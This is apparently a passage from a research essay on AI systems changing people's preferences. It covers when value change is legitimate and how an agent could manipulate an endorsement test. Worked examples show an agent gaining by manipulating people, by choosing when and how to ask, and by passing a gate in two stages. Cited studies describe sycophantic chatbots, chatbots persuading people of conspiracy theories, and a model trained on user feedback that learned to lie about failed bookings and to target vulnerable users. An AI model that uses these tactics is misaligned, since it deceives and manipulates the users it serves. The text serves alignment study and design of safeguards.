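Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* starts from the process by which a preference changes, and compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds jazz so dull that he falls asleep at a concert, but he suspects there is something in it he hasn't yet grasped. He spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love it. Elsa comes to love it after joining a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. Most people would object to Elsa's change but not to Daniel's, and the resulting taste can't explain the difference because it is the same in both cases.

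Ammann says the difference is how far each of them determined the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meetings, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to choose. Ammann calls Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, and allows for cases in between, such as Finley's. Finley had no interest in jazz until a recommender system kept suggesting videos about it, and became obsessed within weeks. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to learn anything either, and the platform had commercial reasons to encourage compulsive watching.

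Ammann concludes from this that AI systems should not cause illegitimate value changes or prevent legitimate ones, and *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* sets out the same requirement. An objective that only protects people from influence meets half of it. The eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared all risk either causing illegitimate changes or preventing legitimate ones.

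A system can prevent legitimate changes in what people value without refusing any request. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that explicit measures of what we value narrow our attention. A school that tracks grade averages may gradually stop noticing curiosity, and then it is unlikely to discover that its measure left something out. Similarly, an assistant that suggests hobbies by optimising for a fixed list of someone's values will rarely lead them to anything new they might learn to value.

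Self-determination is easier to recognise in Daniel and Elsa than in ordinary conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, sets out working criteria for cases in which an AI distorts someone's values. The criteria exclude conversations in which the AI helps a user express values she already held, corrects a factual mistake and so leads her to adjust a moral view, or offers a perspective that she considers before reaching her own conclusions. These distinctions are sensible, but they rely on what shows up in the conversation. The chatbots that Teng and colleagues studied changed people's moral values largely without their noticing, and people can't stop or redirect a change they haven't noticed.

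Kanwal and Tran suggest limits that don't depend on such judgements. They would cap how far a system may move someone's preferences, both in any single step and in total over a period. The single-step cap would give Mira time to notice what was happening. But Daniel may have changed as much as Elsa did, so a cap on the total could not separate them.

One reader of Ammann's argument objected that a change could be illegitimate and still acceptable. A person might sensibly agree to cross a precarious bridge without the option of stopping, if stopping halfway risked injury, and might similarly agree to a change of values that she couldn't interrupt. If her present self and her idealised self both endorse the change, forbidding it because she couldn't interrupt it seems perverse. Ammann took this example seriously but was wary of relying on an idealised self, because there may be several such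 selves and nobody knows what they would accept. Ammann also conceded that insisting on legitimacy means giving up some good changes. It would rule out a button that made everyone peaceful, unless pressing it somehow involved a legitimate process for each person.

Conversely, someone could freely and gradually acquire a taste for malicious gossip, with every opportunity to stop, and still disown it on reflection. Self-determination and reflective endorsement are therefore different tests, and a designer who wants both has to decide what happens when they give different results. The bridge example suggests that a person can sometimes consent in advance to losing control of a change, provided she understands what she is agreeing to.

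*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) combines the two ideas without ranking them. It calls for reflective endorsement, disclosure, reversibility and a chance to contest the influence. It also calls for stricter standards for systems with more power over people's preferences.

### Predicting a verdict nobody has given

To use reflective endorsement in an objective, the player must predict what Mira would say in a state of mind she will probably never reach. Even her present preferences are hard to infer. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, since overtaken by newer models, watched demonstrations of tasks and correctly named about 63 per cent of preferences between options and 52 per cent of preferences about sequences of actions. After watching people wash fruit before cutting it, the model often skipped the washing. Those researchers could check the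 model's answers. Better models will make better predictions about Mira, but if she never reflects, there will be no record of her verdict to train or test them on.

An error in the prediction matters because the verdict determines who scores everything that follows. Suppose again that Mira has twelve evenings left, and that the player assigns probability p to her endorsing a change. The player never learns the true verdict, so after the change it either serves the new taste or goes back to pop, whichever has the higher expected score. The lessons are then worth the larger of 20p and 10, and the jingle campaign is worth the larger of 30p and 10. Playing pop throughout is worth 12.

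| Predicted chance that Mira would endorse the change | Lessons | Jingle campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 15 |
| 70% | 14 | 21 |
| 100% | 20 | 30 |

The player will give the lessons only if it is more than 60 per cent confident that Mira would endorse them, but it needs only 40 per cent confidence for the jingles. The stronger the taste a campaign creates, the less confident the player has to be that Mira would endorse it.

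The designer could remove this bias with a fixed threshold, having the player ignore any change that falls below, say, 90 per cent. But the player can still choose among many changes. Suppose the predictor wrongly passes one objectionable campaign in a hundred and the player considers 200 such campaigns. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 87 per cent, and the player will choose that one over the lessons if it would score higher. Raising the threshold reduces these errors but makes the player miss more of the changes Mira would have welcomed. If the predictor wrongly predicts that she would reject the lessons, she gets 12 points of pop when she could have had 20 points of jazz.

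### Whether reflection ends in one place

There may be several true verdicts for the player to predict, not just one as assumed so far. Suppose Mira is thinking about whether to become someone who loves difficult music. She reads an essay arguing that easy pleasures dull the attention, and her sister tells her what certain pop songs meant to their family. If she reads the essay first, her sister's story may seem sentimental, but if she hears the story first, the essay may seem snobbish. The order could lead her to opposite conclusions from the same information.

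The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this problem with a novel that turns most of its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would have the same effect on her. After reading it, she would say that it had opened her eyes, but beforehand she might regard it as brainwashing. More facts can't settle whether her reflection should include the novel.

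Asking the person how she wants to reflect doesn't easily settle which reflection procedure to use. Her present views about reflection may conflict, or they may lead her to stop asking questions too early. Her idealised views are no help until someone has decided how to idealise her. Her approval of a procedure after going through it isn't enough either, because successful brainwashing can produce the same approval.

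One reply is that different courses of reflection may lead to the same verdict. Mira might reach the same view of the jingle campaign by almost any route, even if her view of difficult music depended on what she read first. Carlsmith grants that idealised selves who disagree about a lot may still all reject some things, such as a life devoted to eating as many bricks as possible. A designer could simulate many courses of reflection and admit a change only if nearly all ended in approval. This rule would probably admit more changes than ParetoUD does, because Mira's courses of reflection all start from the same person and the same facts. It would still leave many questions of taste undecided, and someone would have to choose which courses to simulate.

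Another reply is to idealise in small steps, with each version of the person approving the next. The first steps are easy to accept, since few people object to being rested and better informed. But many small changes can add up to a large one, as with Opryshko and colleagues' agent, which judged its updates one training step at a time.

Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves can advise a person but have no final authority, and that some of her values are hers to create. This position is reasonable for someone deciding how to live, but less useful for a music player, which has to play something this evening and cannot make Mira's choice for her.

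### Changes that cannot be judged in advance

Careful thought may also fail because Mira needs to know what the change would be like, and thinking can't tell her. L. A. Paul opens her book on transformative experience with a chapter called *Becoming a Vampire*, in which she imagines a person who has one chance to become a vampire. The person can't learn what that is like by reflecting. All her friends have done it and say it is wonderful, but they can't explain why to a human, and they now have the preferences of vampires.

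Paul finds the same structure in ordinary life. Someone who has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, can't choose between durian and pineapple for breakfast by asking which taste she prefers. The choice doesn't matter much, so she can just try the durian. A man who has been deaf from birth faces a much bigger decision about whether to get a cochlear implant, an electronic device that could let him hear. He can't know what hearing would be like for him, and it might change what he cares about. Having a first child might also change what a person cares about.

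This creates a dilemma for the endorsement test. If the reflecting Mira has not experienced jazz as a jazz lover does, she lacks the information she needs. If the procedure somehow gives her that experience, it may already have made her a jazz lover, and her approval is then much like the later Mira's.

Statistics partly solve this problem. The player can find out how people like Mira felt after taking lessons, and it can predict what she would say without knowing what jazz is like. Paul accepts that such evidence is useful but thinks that relying on it alone leaves out something people care about, which is what the experience would be like for them. The statistics may also come from people whom the experience has changed, as the vampires' reports do.

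Paul's answer is that people can choose according to whether they want to discover who they will become. In *Transformative Experience*, a review of her book, Bykvist (2015) points out that this discovery must have value whether the experience turns out to be good or bad. Mira could therefore endorse the lessons without knowing whether she will enjoy jazz. But a change toward jingles would also bring discovery, so her view of the means, rather than the value of discovery, has to explain why she should want one change and not the other.

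Daniel's case suggests that the ignorance is often only partial. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can act on a partial grasp of a value they hope to understand better later. Daniel didn't know what it was like to love jazz, but he had some reason to think it was worth finding out. A designer could accept that reason as enough for the player to begin, as long as Daniel could stop. The designer could then ask him again as he learned more.

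Refusing to count anything that a person can't judge in advance also has a drawback. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants tied to people's past preferences may keep them from experiences that would help them grow. In its simulations, stronger ties to past preferences lowered people's overall utility, although an assistant that quickly updated its model of its users might offset the loss. But fast updating would help Mira's player follow her into jingles just as quickly as into jazz.

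### Preferences shaped by deprivation

A person may also endorse a preference because she has never had a real alternative. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, the philosopher Jon Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that adjust in this way to what is possible. If only the fox's wants matter, keeping the grapes from him does no harm, since he doesn't want them. Elster objects that the fox dislikes the grapes because he can't have them, so his dislike can hardly justify keeping them from him.

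Suppose Mira's player loses its licence for opera, and she gradually comes to think opera is ridiculous. If the licence returns, the player must decide whether her contempt should count. She may well endorse it, even after careful thought, because she now judges opera by a taste that its absence helped form.

Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences. Circumstances shape what people like to eat and which careers they want, and this doesn't make their preferences irrational. Someone who can no longer do the work she trained for may come to love another job, and it would be odd to call her new preference defective merely because she lost the old option. Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection, and he considers the endorsed ones worth pursuing.

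This defence works better for the woman with the new job than for someone whose deprivation has also affected how she judges her life. A person who grew up hearing that education was not for people like her may reflect sincerely and still not want it. Bruckner admits that not every kind of reflection is good enough and that requiring full information would be too demanding. He leaves a better account of reflection to later work.

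More information would help in some cases. On one reading of the fable, the fox has a false belief about the grapes, and eating one would correct it. On another, the grapes are as sweet as ever but his taste has changed, so they really are too sour for him, and knowing everything about them would not change his mind. He might still reconsider if he learned why his taste had changed, and a designer could ask whether he would keep the new taste if the grapes came within reach. For Mira, the player could offer a few evenings of opera before counting her contempt for it. She might dislike every one of them, but her verdict would then depend less on what the player had been able to play.

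## How endorsement can be manipulated

A player that lets Mira try a few evenings of opera also picks the recordings, decides when to ask for her verdict and words the question. If it will score more when she approves, it has a reason to make each of these choices with her approval in mind. Any endorsement test that relies on a judgement the agent can influence has this problem:

1. The objective lets a changed evaluator score the agent only if the person endorses the change.
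2. The system learns whether she endorses it from a judgement she gives at some particular moment.
3. The agent's actions can influence that judgement.
4. The agent expects a higher score if the changed evaluator takes over.
5. The agent can therefore raise its score by producing endorsement, whether or not she would otherwise have given it.

### A second path to the reward

Without a test, the path that an anti-tampering objective has to close is

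action → preferences → evaluator → reward.

An endorsement test reopens this path, but only for changes the person approves. Since the agent can affect her approval, there is now a second path:

action → endorsement → evaluator → reward.

By the criterion for control incentives, the diagram allows an incentive to control her endorsement.

The player can also have an incentive to discourage Mira from endorsing a change. Suppose she is becoming a more demanding listener without any help from the player, and the most it could score under her new preferences is 0.5 an evening. As long as she doesn't endorse the change, pop still scores 1 under her old preferences, so the player gains by convincing her that her new standards are mere snobbery. An endorsement test can therefore cause lock-in as well as manipulation, because the agent scores higher without her endorsement whenever her new preferences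 would be harder to satisfy.

A designer would surely want the test to count only endorsement that the person reached without manipulation, but that requires a way to tell manipulation from honest persuasion, which the test was supposed to provide. A designer who could already tell them apart could apply that distinction directly to the change in Mira's taste. Asking Mira whether she approves of how she came to endorse the change doesn't help either, because the player can influence that answer too.

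A better reply is that the agent may never act on the incentive. In their work on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may not have enough data, training or ability to act on it. Whether a capable agent would do so depends on what it would have to give up and how often manipulation works.

### Ten steps with one person

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent has ten steps with a person. It earns a reward of 1 per step under her old preference and 3 per step once she has endorsed a particular new one. It can argue openly for the change, which takes one step and wins her endorsement half the time, or manipulate her, which takes two steps and works 95 per cent of the time. It earns nothing during the steps it spends on either method, and if the method fails, its reward is still based on her old preference.

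| Policy | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 10 × 1 | 10 |
| Argue openly | 9 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) | 18 |
| Manipulate | 8 × (0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1) | 23.2 |
| Argue openly, then manipulate if that fails | 0.5 × 27 + 0.5 × 7 × 2.9 | 23.65 |

If open argument persuades only the people who would endorse the change once they understood it, the extra endorsements that manipulation wins all come from people who would have refused. Manipulation beats open argument at any success rate above 62.5 per cent, so it doesn't need to work 95 per cent of the time. Longer interactions also favour manipulation. Open argument is slightly better over four steps, at 6 against 5.8, but manipulation leads by 8.7 to 8 over five.

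The best policy in the table is to argue honestly first and manipulate only the people who aren't convinced, assuming that a failed argument doesn't put them on their guard. Half of the people would then encounter only honest argument, and an auditor who read a few conversations could easily miss the manipulation of the others.

### How the attack differs from test to test

When a person's later self judges a preference change, the agent only has to turn the person into someone who approves of it. In their comparison of objectives, Carroll and colleagues say that final reward gives an agent "carte blanche" to influence people.

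The player may still be able to manipulate the gate that relies on meta-preferences, although this gate looks safer. The last evaluator to pass the test judges the next one, so in principle the player can't change Mira and then ask the changed Mira. But only the present Mira can answer questions, and the player may already have influenced her by the time it asks.

Even with a perfect record of the old Mira's views, the player could get past the gate in two stages. It could first spend one evening persuading her to care less about where music comes from. She approves of this change because she would like to be more open-minded, and the open-minded Mira becomes the evaluator. She doesn't object to the jingle campaign, so it passes as well. The persuasion and the campaign take three of the twelve evenings, and the other nine bring in 3 each, for a total of 27, compared with 20 from the jazz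 lessons. The plan passes because the gate checks only the next change, even though the original Mira would have refused the plan as a whole.

If the test relies on reflection, the agent can influence the result without saying anything false, by controlling what the person reflects on and when. For example, a player that would score higher if Mira loved difficult music would make sure she read the essay on easy pleasures before she heard her sister's story about the family's pop songs.

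Choosing when to ask can be enough to manipulate someone's endorsement. Diana's trainer could ask for permission to nudge her just after a workout, when she is most likely to agree. Or suppose Mira is undecided about the jingles and would say yes on four evenings out of ten. If her answers are independent, a player that asks every evening and stops at the first yes will get her approval within five evenings about 92 per cent of the time, without changing her mind.

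The wording of the question can also affect whether people endorse a change. "Would you like to broaden your taste?" and "Would you like a sponsor to train you to enjoy its jingles?" could both describe the same campaign. Carroll and colleagues add that people may be inclined to say yes when asked whether a system has changed them, so asking can bias the answer.

### Explaining choices one never made

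People can fail to notice when an opinion is not their own, which makes these attacks more worrying. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenters then presented the other face as the one the person had chosen. People often failed to notice and explained why they preferred the face they had actually rejected. The researchers call this choice blindness.

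Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether planted opinions last. They asked 140 people in Sweden to rate 12 political statements on a tablet, such as that all schoolchildren should get free help with homework. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with each person. The tablet had secretly moved two of these to the other side of the scale, turning agreement into disagreement or the reverse. People could correct any answer, but they did not correct 52 per cent of the altered ones.

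A few minutes later, people rated the same statements again on paper. Of the altered answers they had accepted, 73 per cent now fell on the opposite side of the scale from their original opinion. After a week, 41 per cent still did. For unaltered answers, the figures were 11 and 12 per cent.

Half of the participants had to give reasons for their supposed opinions, while the others only had to confirm them. Among the altered answers that people accepted, those they had explained moved about 10 points further on a 100-point scale. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results. This is a problem for tests based on reflection. A designer might ask Mira to explain why she approves of her new taste, hoping to expose a manipulated answer, but looking for reasons might make her more attached to the taste.

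Memory may not help her either. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, a 2017 study, people tried to recall their original answers after a similar trick. When they had accepted an altered answer, they later remembered the original as closer to the altered version 68 per cent of the time. A system that needed Mira's earlier opinion therefore could not rely on asking her later what she used to think. The experiments also cast doubt on Ashton and Franklin's suggestion that recommenders show people their inferred preferences and let them correct mistakes. People who accept a false record of answers they gave minutes ago may also accept a false profile.

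How often people notice varies a great deal. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered voters' answers before a Swedish general election so that they seemed to belong to the opposing political camp. The voters detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that 94 per cent of voters accepted ratings of rival candidates that researchers had secretly made more moderate, and gave reasons for them.

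*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that secretly altering people's answers did not change how they intended to vote in Argentina, although it had in Sweden. Some opinions were very hard to alter. People were also less confident in altered answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Strandberg and colleagues likewise found that people were most likely to correct an answer if their original view was both extreme and confident.

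Confidence might therefore help to expose planted opinions. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* notes that survey designers already ask people how certain they are. But if an endorsement test counted only confident approval, the agent would have a reason to make people confident as well. People in all these experiments were wrong about what they had said, so the experiments don't show that someone who remembers her old taste correctly would accept a new one as easily.

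### Flattering chatbots and their ratings

Chatbots can make people more confident simply by agreeing with them. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more than people did. The researchers collected 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, choosing posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The models said the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases, on average.

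Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

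The participants rated the chatbot, not the change in their attitudes, and someone might like a chatbot but regret its effect on a friendship. Still, the experiment shows how a system that treats high ratings as endorsement would score a chatbot higher after it had made its users more self-righteous.

Later studies agree that people like validation, but not that people always want more of it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 per cent. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This fits poorly with the idea that people mistake flattery for good advice, and they may instead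 be choosing it knowingly.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares four versions of a chatbot. The objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the ordinary version averaged 4.41 and 4.26. Two versions designed to be more sycophantic scored slightly lower than the ordinary one, so more flattery than usual did not raise these ratings.

Knowing about the flattery may not protect people from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot but did not make it less persuasive. If that result holds more widely, Mira could know that the player was trying to win her approval and still give it.

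### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The ten-step example assumes that manipulation works much better than open argument. Research on conspiracy theories suggests that the gap may be smaller, at least for beliefs. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) used AI conversations to talk people out of conspiracy theories about recent events. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested AI persuasion both for and against conspiracy theories.

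In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot, which argued either for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The difference in size between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant for either version, although arguments against the theories more often produced very large changes in belief.

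An agent that needs people's endorsement could manipulate them even if it were only about as good at misleading them as at informing them, because it could then argue for whichever preference change raised its score.

People's ratings did not reveal the deception. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the strength of the chatbot's arguments 4.11 out of 5, while those who heard the case against rated it 3.84. The first group also found the chatbot more informative, less adversarial and just as unbiased. Part of the reason may be that everyone had picked a theory they found partly credible, so the chatbot that argued for it was agreeing with them.

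When a second conversation refuted the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. One participant was 49 per cent sure that the government controls people's behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft, then 99 per cent sure after talking to the chatbot and 10 per cent sure after the correction. These corrections came almost immediately, so a correction weeks later might have a different effect.

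This supports tests that require informed endorsement, but accurate information is not enough. In the third experiment, GPT-4o had instructions to use only accurate arguments, but it still raised belief in the conspiracies by 4.6 points, though arguments against them lowered it by 11. Most of what it said in their favour was true, but it emphasised suggestive facts and left out context. A player could do the same with Mira, for example by telling her only about listeners who were glad they had learned to love jingles.

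### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

If manipulated people soon regretted their approval, a system could wait before counting it. *Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence on this from real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The researchers used a privacy-preserving method to classify the conversations by whether Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

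They then looked at conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, whichever of the three kinds of distortion was involved. The results changed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened:

| What seems to have happened | Share of thumbs up | What users typically said |
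|---|---|---|
| The user adopted false beliefs | Above average | Most went on believing |
| The user acted against their own values | Well below average | Many expressed regret |

In one group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of them. Most still believed the theories. In another group of similar size, users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once, including one who wrote that "it wasn't me".

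The difference makes sense because someone who sends a message in another voice can still compare it with what they would have written, while someone who has adopted a false belief judges the conversation by that belief. Waiting would therefore help much more with some changes than with others. If Mira bought a concert ticket because the player had pressed her to, she might regret it by morning, but she might never regret a taste for jingles.

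The researchers could usually detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. They had no ratings of what Claude might have said instead, and people who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical users.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions of ChatGPT's flattery. Some users lost heart when they realised that their confidence in their work rested on it. Others still valued the validation and said it had helped their mental health. People do not always reject an influence when they learn about it, so neither regret nor continued approval is a simple sign of whether the influence was acceptable.

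### Who is easiest to influence, and for how long

People vary widely around the average in how easily they can be persuaded. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues combined their four experiments to estimate the gap between a person's belief in a conspiracy after arguments for it and after arguments against it. The gap was 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views and age made no reliable difference.

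In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly promoted conspiracy theories when told to, but GPT-5.2 usually argued against them instead and lowered belief by 14 points. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the contrast shows that a model's ability to persuade doesn't determine how it will use that ability.

Most of these studies measured beliefs, ratings or intentions shortly after a single interaction. Beliefs are convenient to study because researchers can check them against facts, and corrections can reverse them. A taste for jingles contains no comparable error to correct. Strandberg and colleagues checked political attitudes after a week, and the chatbot experiment by Teng and colleagues checked moral judgements after two weeks. Both found that some of the change had lasted, but this doesn't show that people would have endorsed it. Few experiments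 have followed people's deeper values for months.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments that measure more than opinions, some of which gave participants' decisions real stakes. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. They measured how often a model used manipulative methods and how well those methods worked separately. The distinction matters for an endorsement test because a model that rarely manipulates anyone may still do so effectively when approval depends on it.

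### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model to win approval from simulated users, unlike the experiments so far, which did not train for approval. They had a small language model that had already had safety training talk to users played by other models, which gave its answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training then made the approved kinds of answer more likely, and the researchers repeated the process over several rounds.

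Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when a user wanted encouragement. It also learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. In another setting, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it at first and gave better ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks so that more users would try it. This is close to the worry about endorsement tests, because the model changed what people did and then received the approval that followed.

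Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with almost everyone else. It was much like the fourth policy in the ten-step example, which manipulates only where honest behaviour fails to win approval. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no difference from the original model.

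The main weakness is that no real person gave feedback, and the researchers admit that some of their simulated users were unrealistic. They argue that this matters less if a model can find and exploit even a tiny minority of users. But exploitable users may be easier to identify in simulation than in real life.

Evidence from chatbots in public use has since confirmed part of the problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) trained models to predict whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs up. The predictions agreed well with the paper's main measure of quality, but it concluded that training a chatbot directly on them was unsafe. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the signal rewarded flattery. They also often rated the final answer but not the useful clarifying question that came before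 it, which favoured long answers over questions. An endorsement test could have both faults. Mira may approve at the end of a pleasant evening, and a player that gets no reward for asking what she wants may stop asking.

*Who's in Charge?* reports a test of a system used to score answers during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to lead a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each and used the system to pick the best. Picking from more answers did not much change how often the chosen answer took over the user's judgement. The system therefore did not reward such answers as strongly as users' own ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably discourage them either.

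## Ways to protect the endorsement test

An agent gains by manufacturing endorsement only if it can influence the judgement that counts and expects a higher score once the changed evaluator takes over. A designer can try to remove either condition, or can stop relying on a judgement that the person gives at one moment. Most available remedies come from research on reward learning or philosophical work on personal autonomy. They were not developed for endorsement tests, so applying them to Mira and the ten-step example goes beyond the original work.

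### Asking a person the agent has not influenced

The agent cannot manufacture endorsement if the verdict comes from a version of the person it never touched. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define exactly when an agent can influence what it learns about its own goal. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal that parent names. The banker's goal is easy to achieve and pays 10, while the doctor's pays only 1. Whether the child can exploit this depends on what the parents would say:

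- If both parents would give the same answer, and the child doesn't know which, asking either of them simply reveals a fact. This learning process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other, the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks. The process is unriggable, because no choice shifts the average result. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career.
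- If the mother would certainly say banker and the father doctor, the child picks a career by picking whom to ask. The process is riggable.

In symbols, let h be everything the agent has done and observed, w a possible world, and R a goal the agent might learn. The process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | w) × P(w | h),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. The agent's actions can then change its evidence about which world it is in, but not which goal is right in that world. The process is unriggable if the average of the goals the agent expects to learn is the same under every policy.

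Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. With or without the swap, the chance that its goal is a win for white is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

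An endorsement test could fail in the same way. Suppose half of a service's listeners would endorse a taste for jingles and half would refuse it, and the player would score more by giving the taste to those who would refuse. The player could get a yes from the refusers and a no from the others by changing how it asks each group. The approval rate would still be one half, so an auditor who checked only that rate would find nothing wrong.

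Armstrong and colleagues also tested the career example in a small gridworld, where the agent walks to a parent and then to some money or a stethoscope. Each step lowers the agent's reward by 0.1. The mother's answer counts as correct because the default policy is to go to her. A standard agent learns from whichever parent it actually asks, while a counterfactual agent uses what it would have learned under the default policy.

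| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

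The agent that asks nobody is the most worrying case for an endorsement test. It counts as undecided between the two careers until it asks, and it avoids asking because half of a banker's reward is worth more to it than all of a doctor's. A player might likewise avoid asking Mira about a change if it expected an answer that would make her harder to please.

The counterfactual construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent whose goal is written on paper in an envelope. If the agent must pursue the goal somebody will write there in an hour, it can write one itself. If it must pursue the goal somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, writing its own doesn't change which goal it must pursue. For Mira, the test would depend on what she would have said about the change if the player had never tried to influence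 her.

In the ten-step example, suppose the untouched person would endorse the new preference with probability one half, and that argument and manipulation are both certain to produce it. Open argument takes one step and scores 9 × 2 = 18. Manipulation takes two steps and scores 8 × 2 = 16. Leaving her alone still scores 10. Manipulation no longer scores highest, but only because it is slower. If it took one step and argument took two, manipulation would score 18 and argument 16, because the untouched person decides only whether the new preference counts, not how the agent produces it. A designer would have to ask her about the means as well.

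Even then, the agent gains 8 points by starting a change that nobody requested. That may be harmless once, but if a person would endorse many different changes, the agent could keep arguing for one after another.

The untouched person has also learned nothing from the agent, so if Mira finds after three lessons that jazz bores her, the test still relies on the preferences of a Mira who has had no lessons. The designer must get the procedure right in advance, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, according to Armstrong and colleagues. They also prove that every unriggable process leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable process defined over a larger set of possible worlds. This must hold for the agent that throws its chess games too, so an uninfluenceable process may not learn the goal its designer intended.

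Everitt and colleagues describe another way to make learning uninfluenceable, which they call direct learning. The agent treats what people tell it as evidence about a goal it can never observe. If it knows that a yes came from manipulation, that answer is not evidence about the goal, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating people into saying yes. But the designer must specify how people's answers relate to what they really endorse, including how manipulated people answer. The agent cannot learn this relationship from data, because it never observes what people really endorse. If the designer gets the relationship wrong, the agent may dismiss a sincere answer as uninformative. The approach also assumes that Mira has a settled verdict to discover, which is doubtful if the order in which she hears two arguments could change her mind.

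### Counting a change without planning on it

An agent has no motive to win endorsement if it never expects to benefit from the new evaluator. An agent that plans with its current evaluator and ignores future changes to it already meets this condition. By default, such an agent accepts every change, but a designer could add an endorsement test when the evaluator is updated. If Mira came to love jazz and endorsed the change, the player would serve that taste from the next evening, but it would not have relied on the change in any earlier plan.

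The table compares the three designs in the ten-step example.

| Policy | Her actual approval counts | The untouched person's approval counts | Approved changes count, but never in planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
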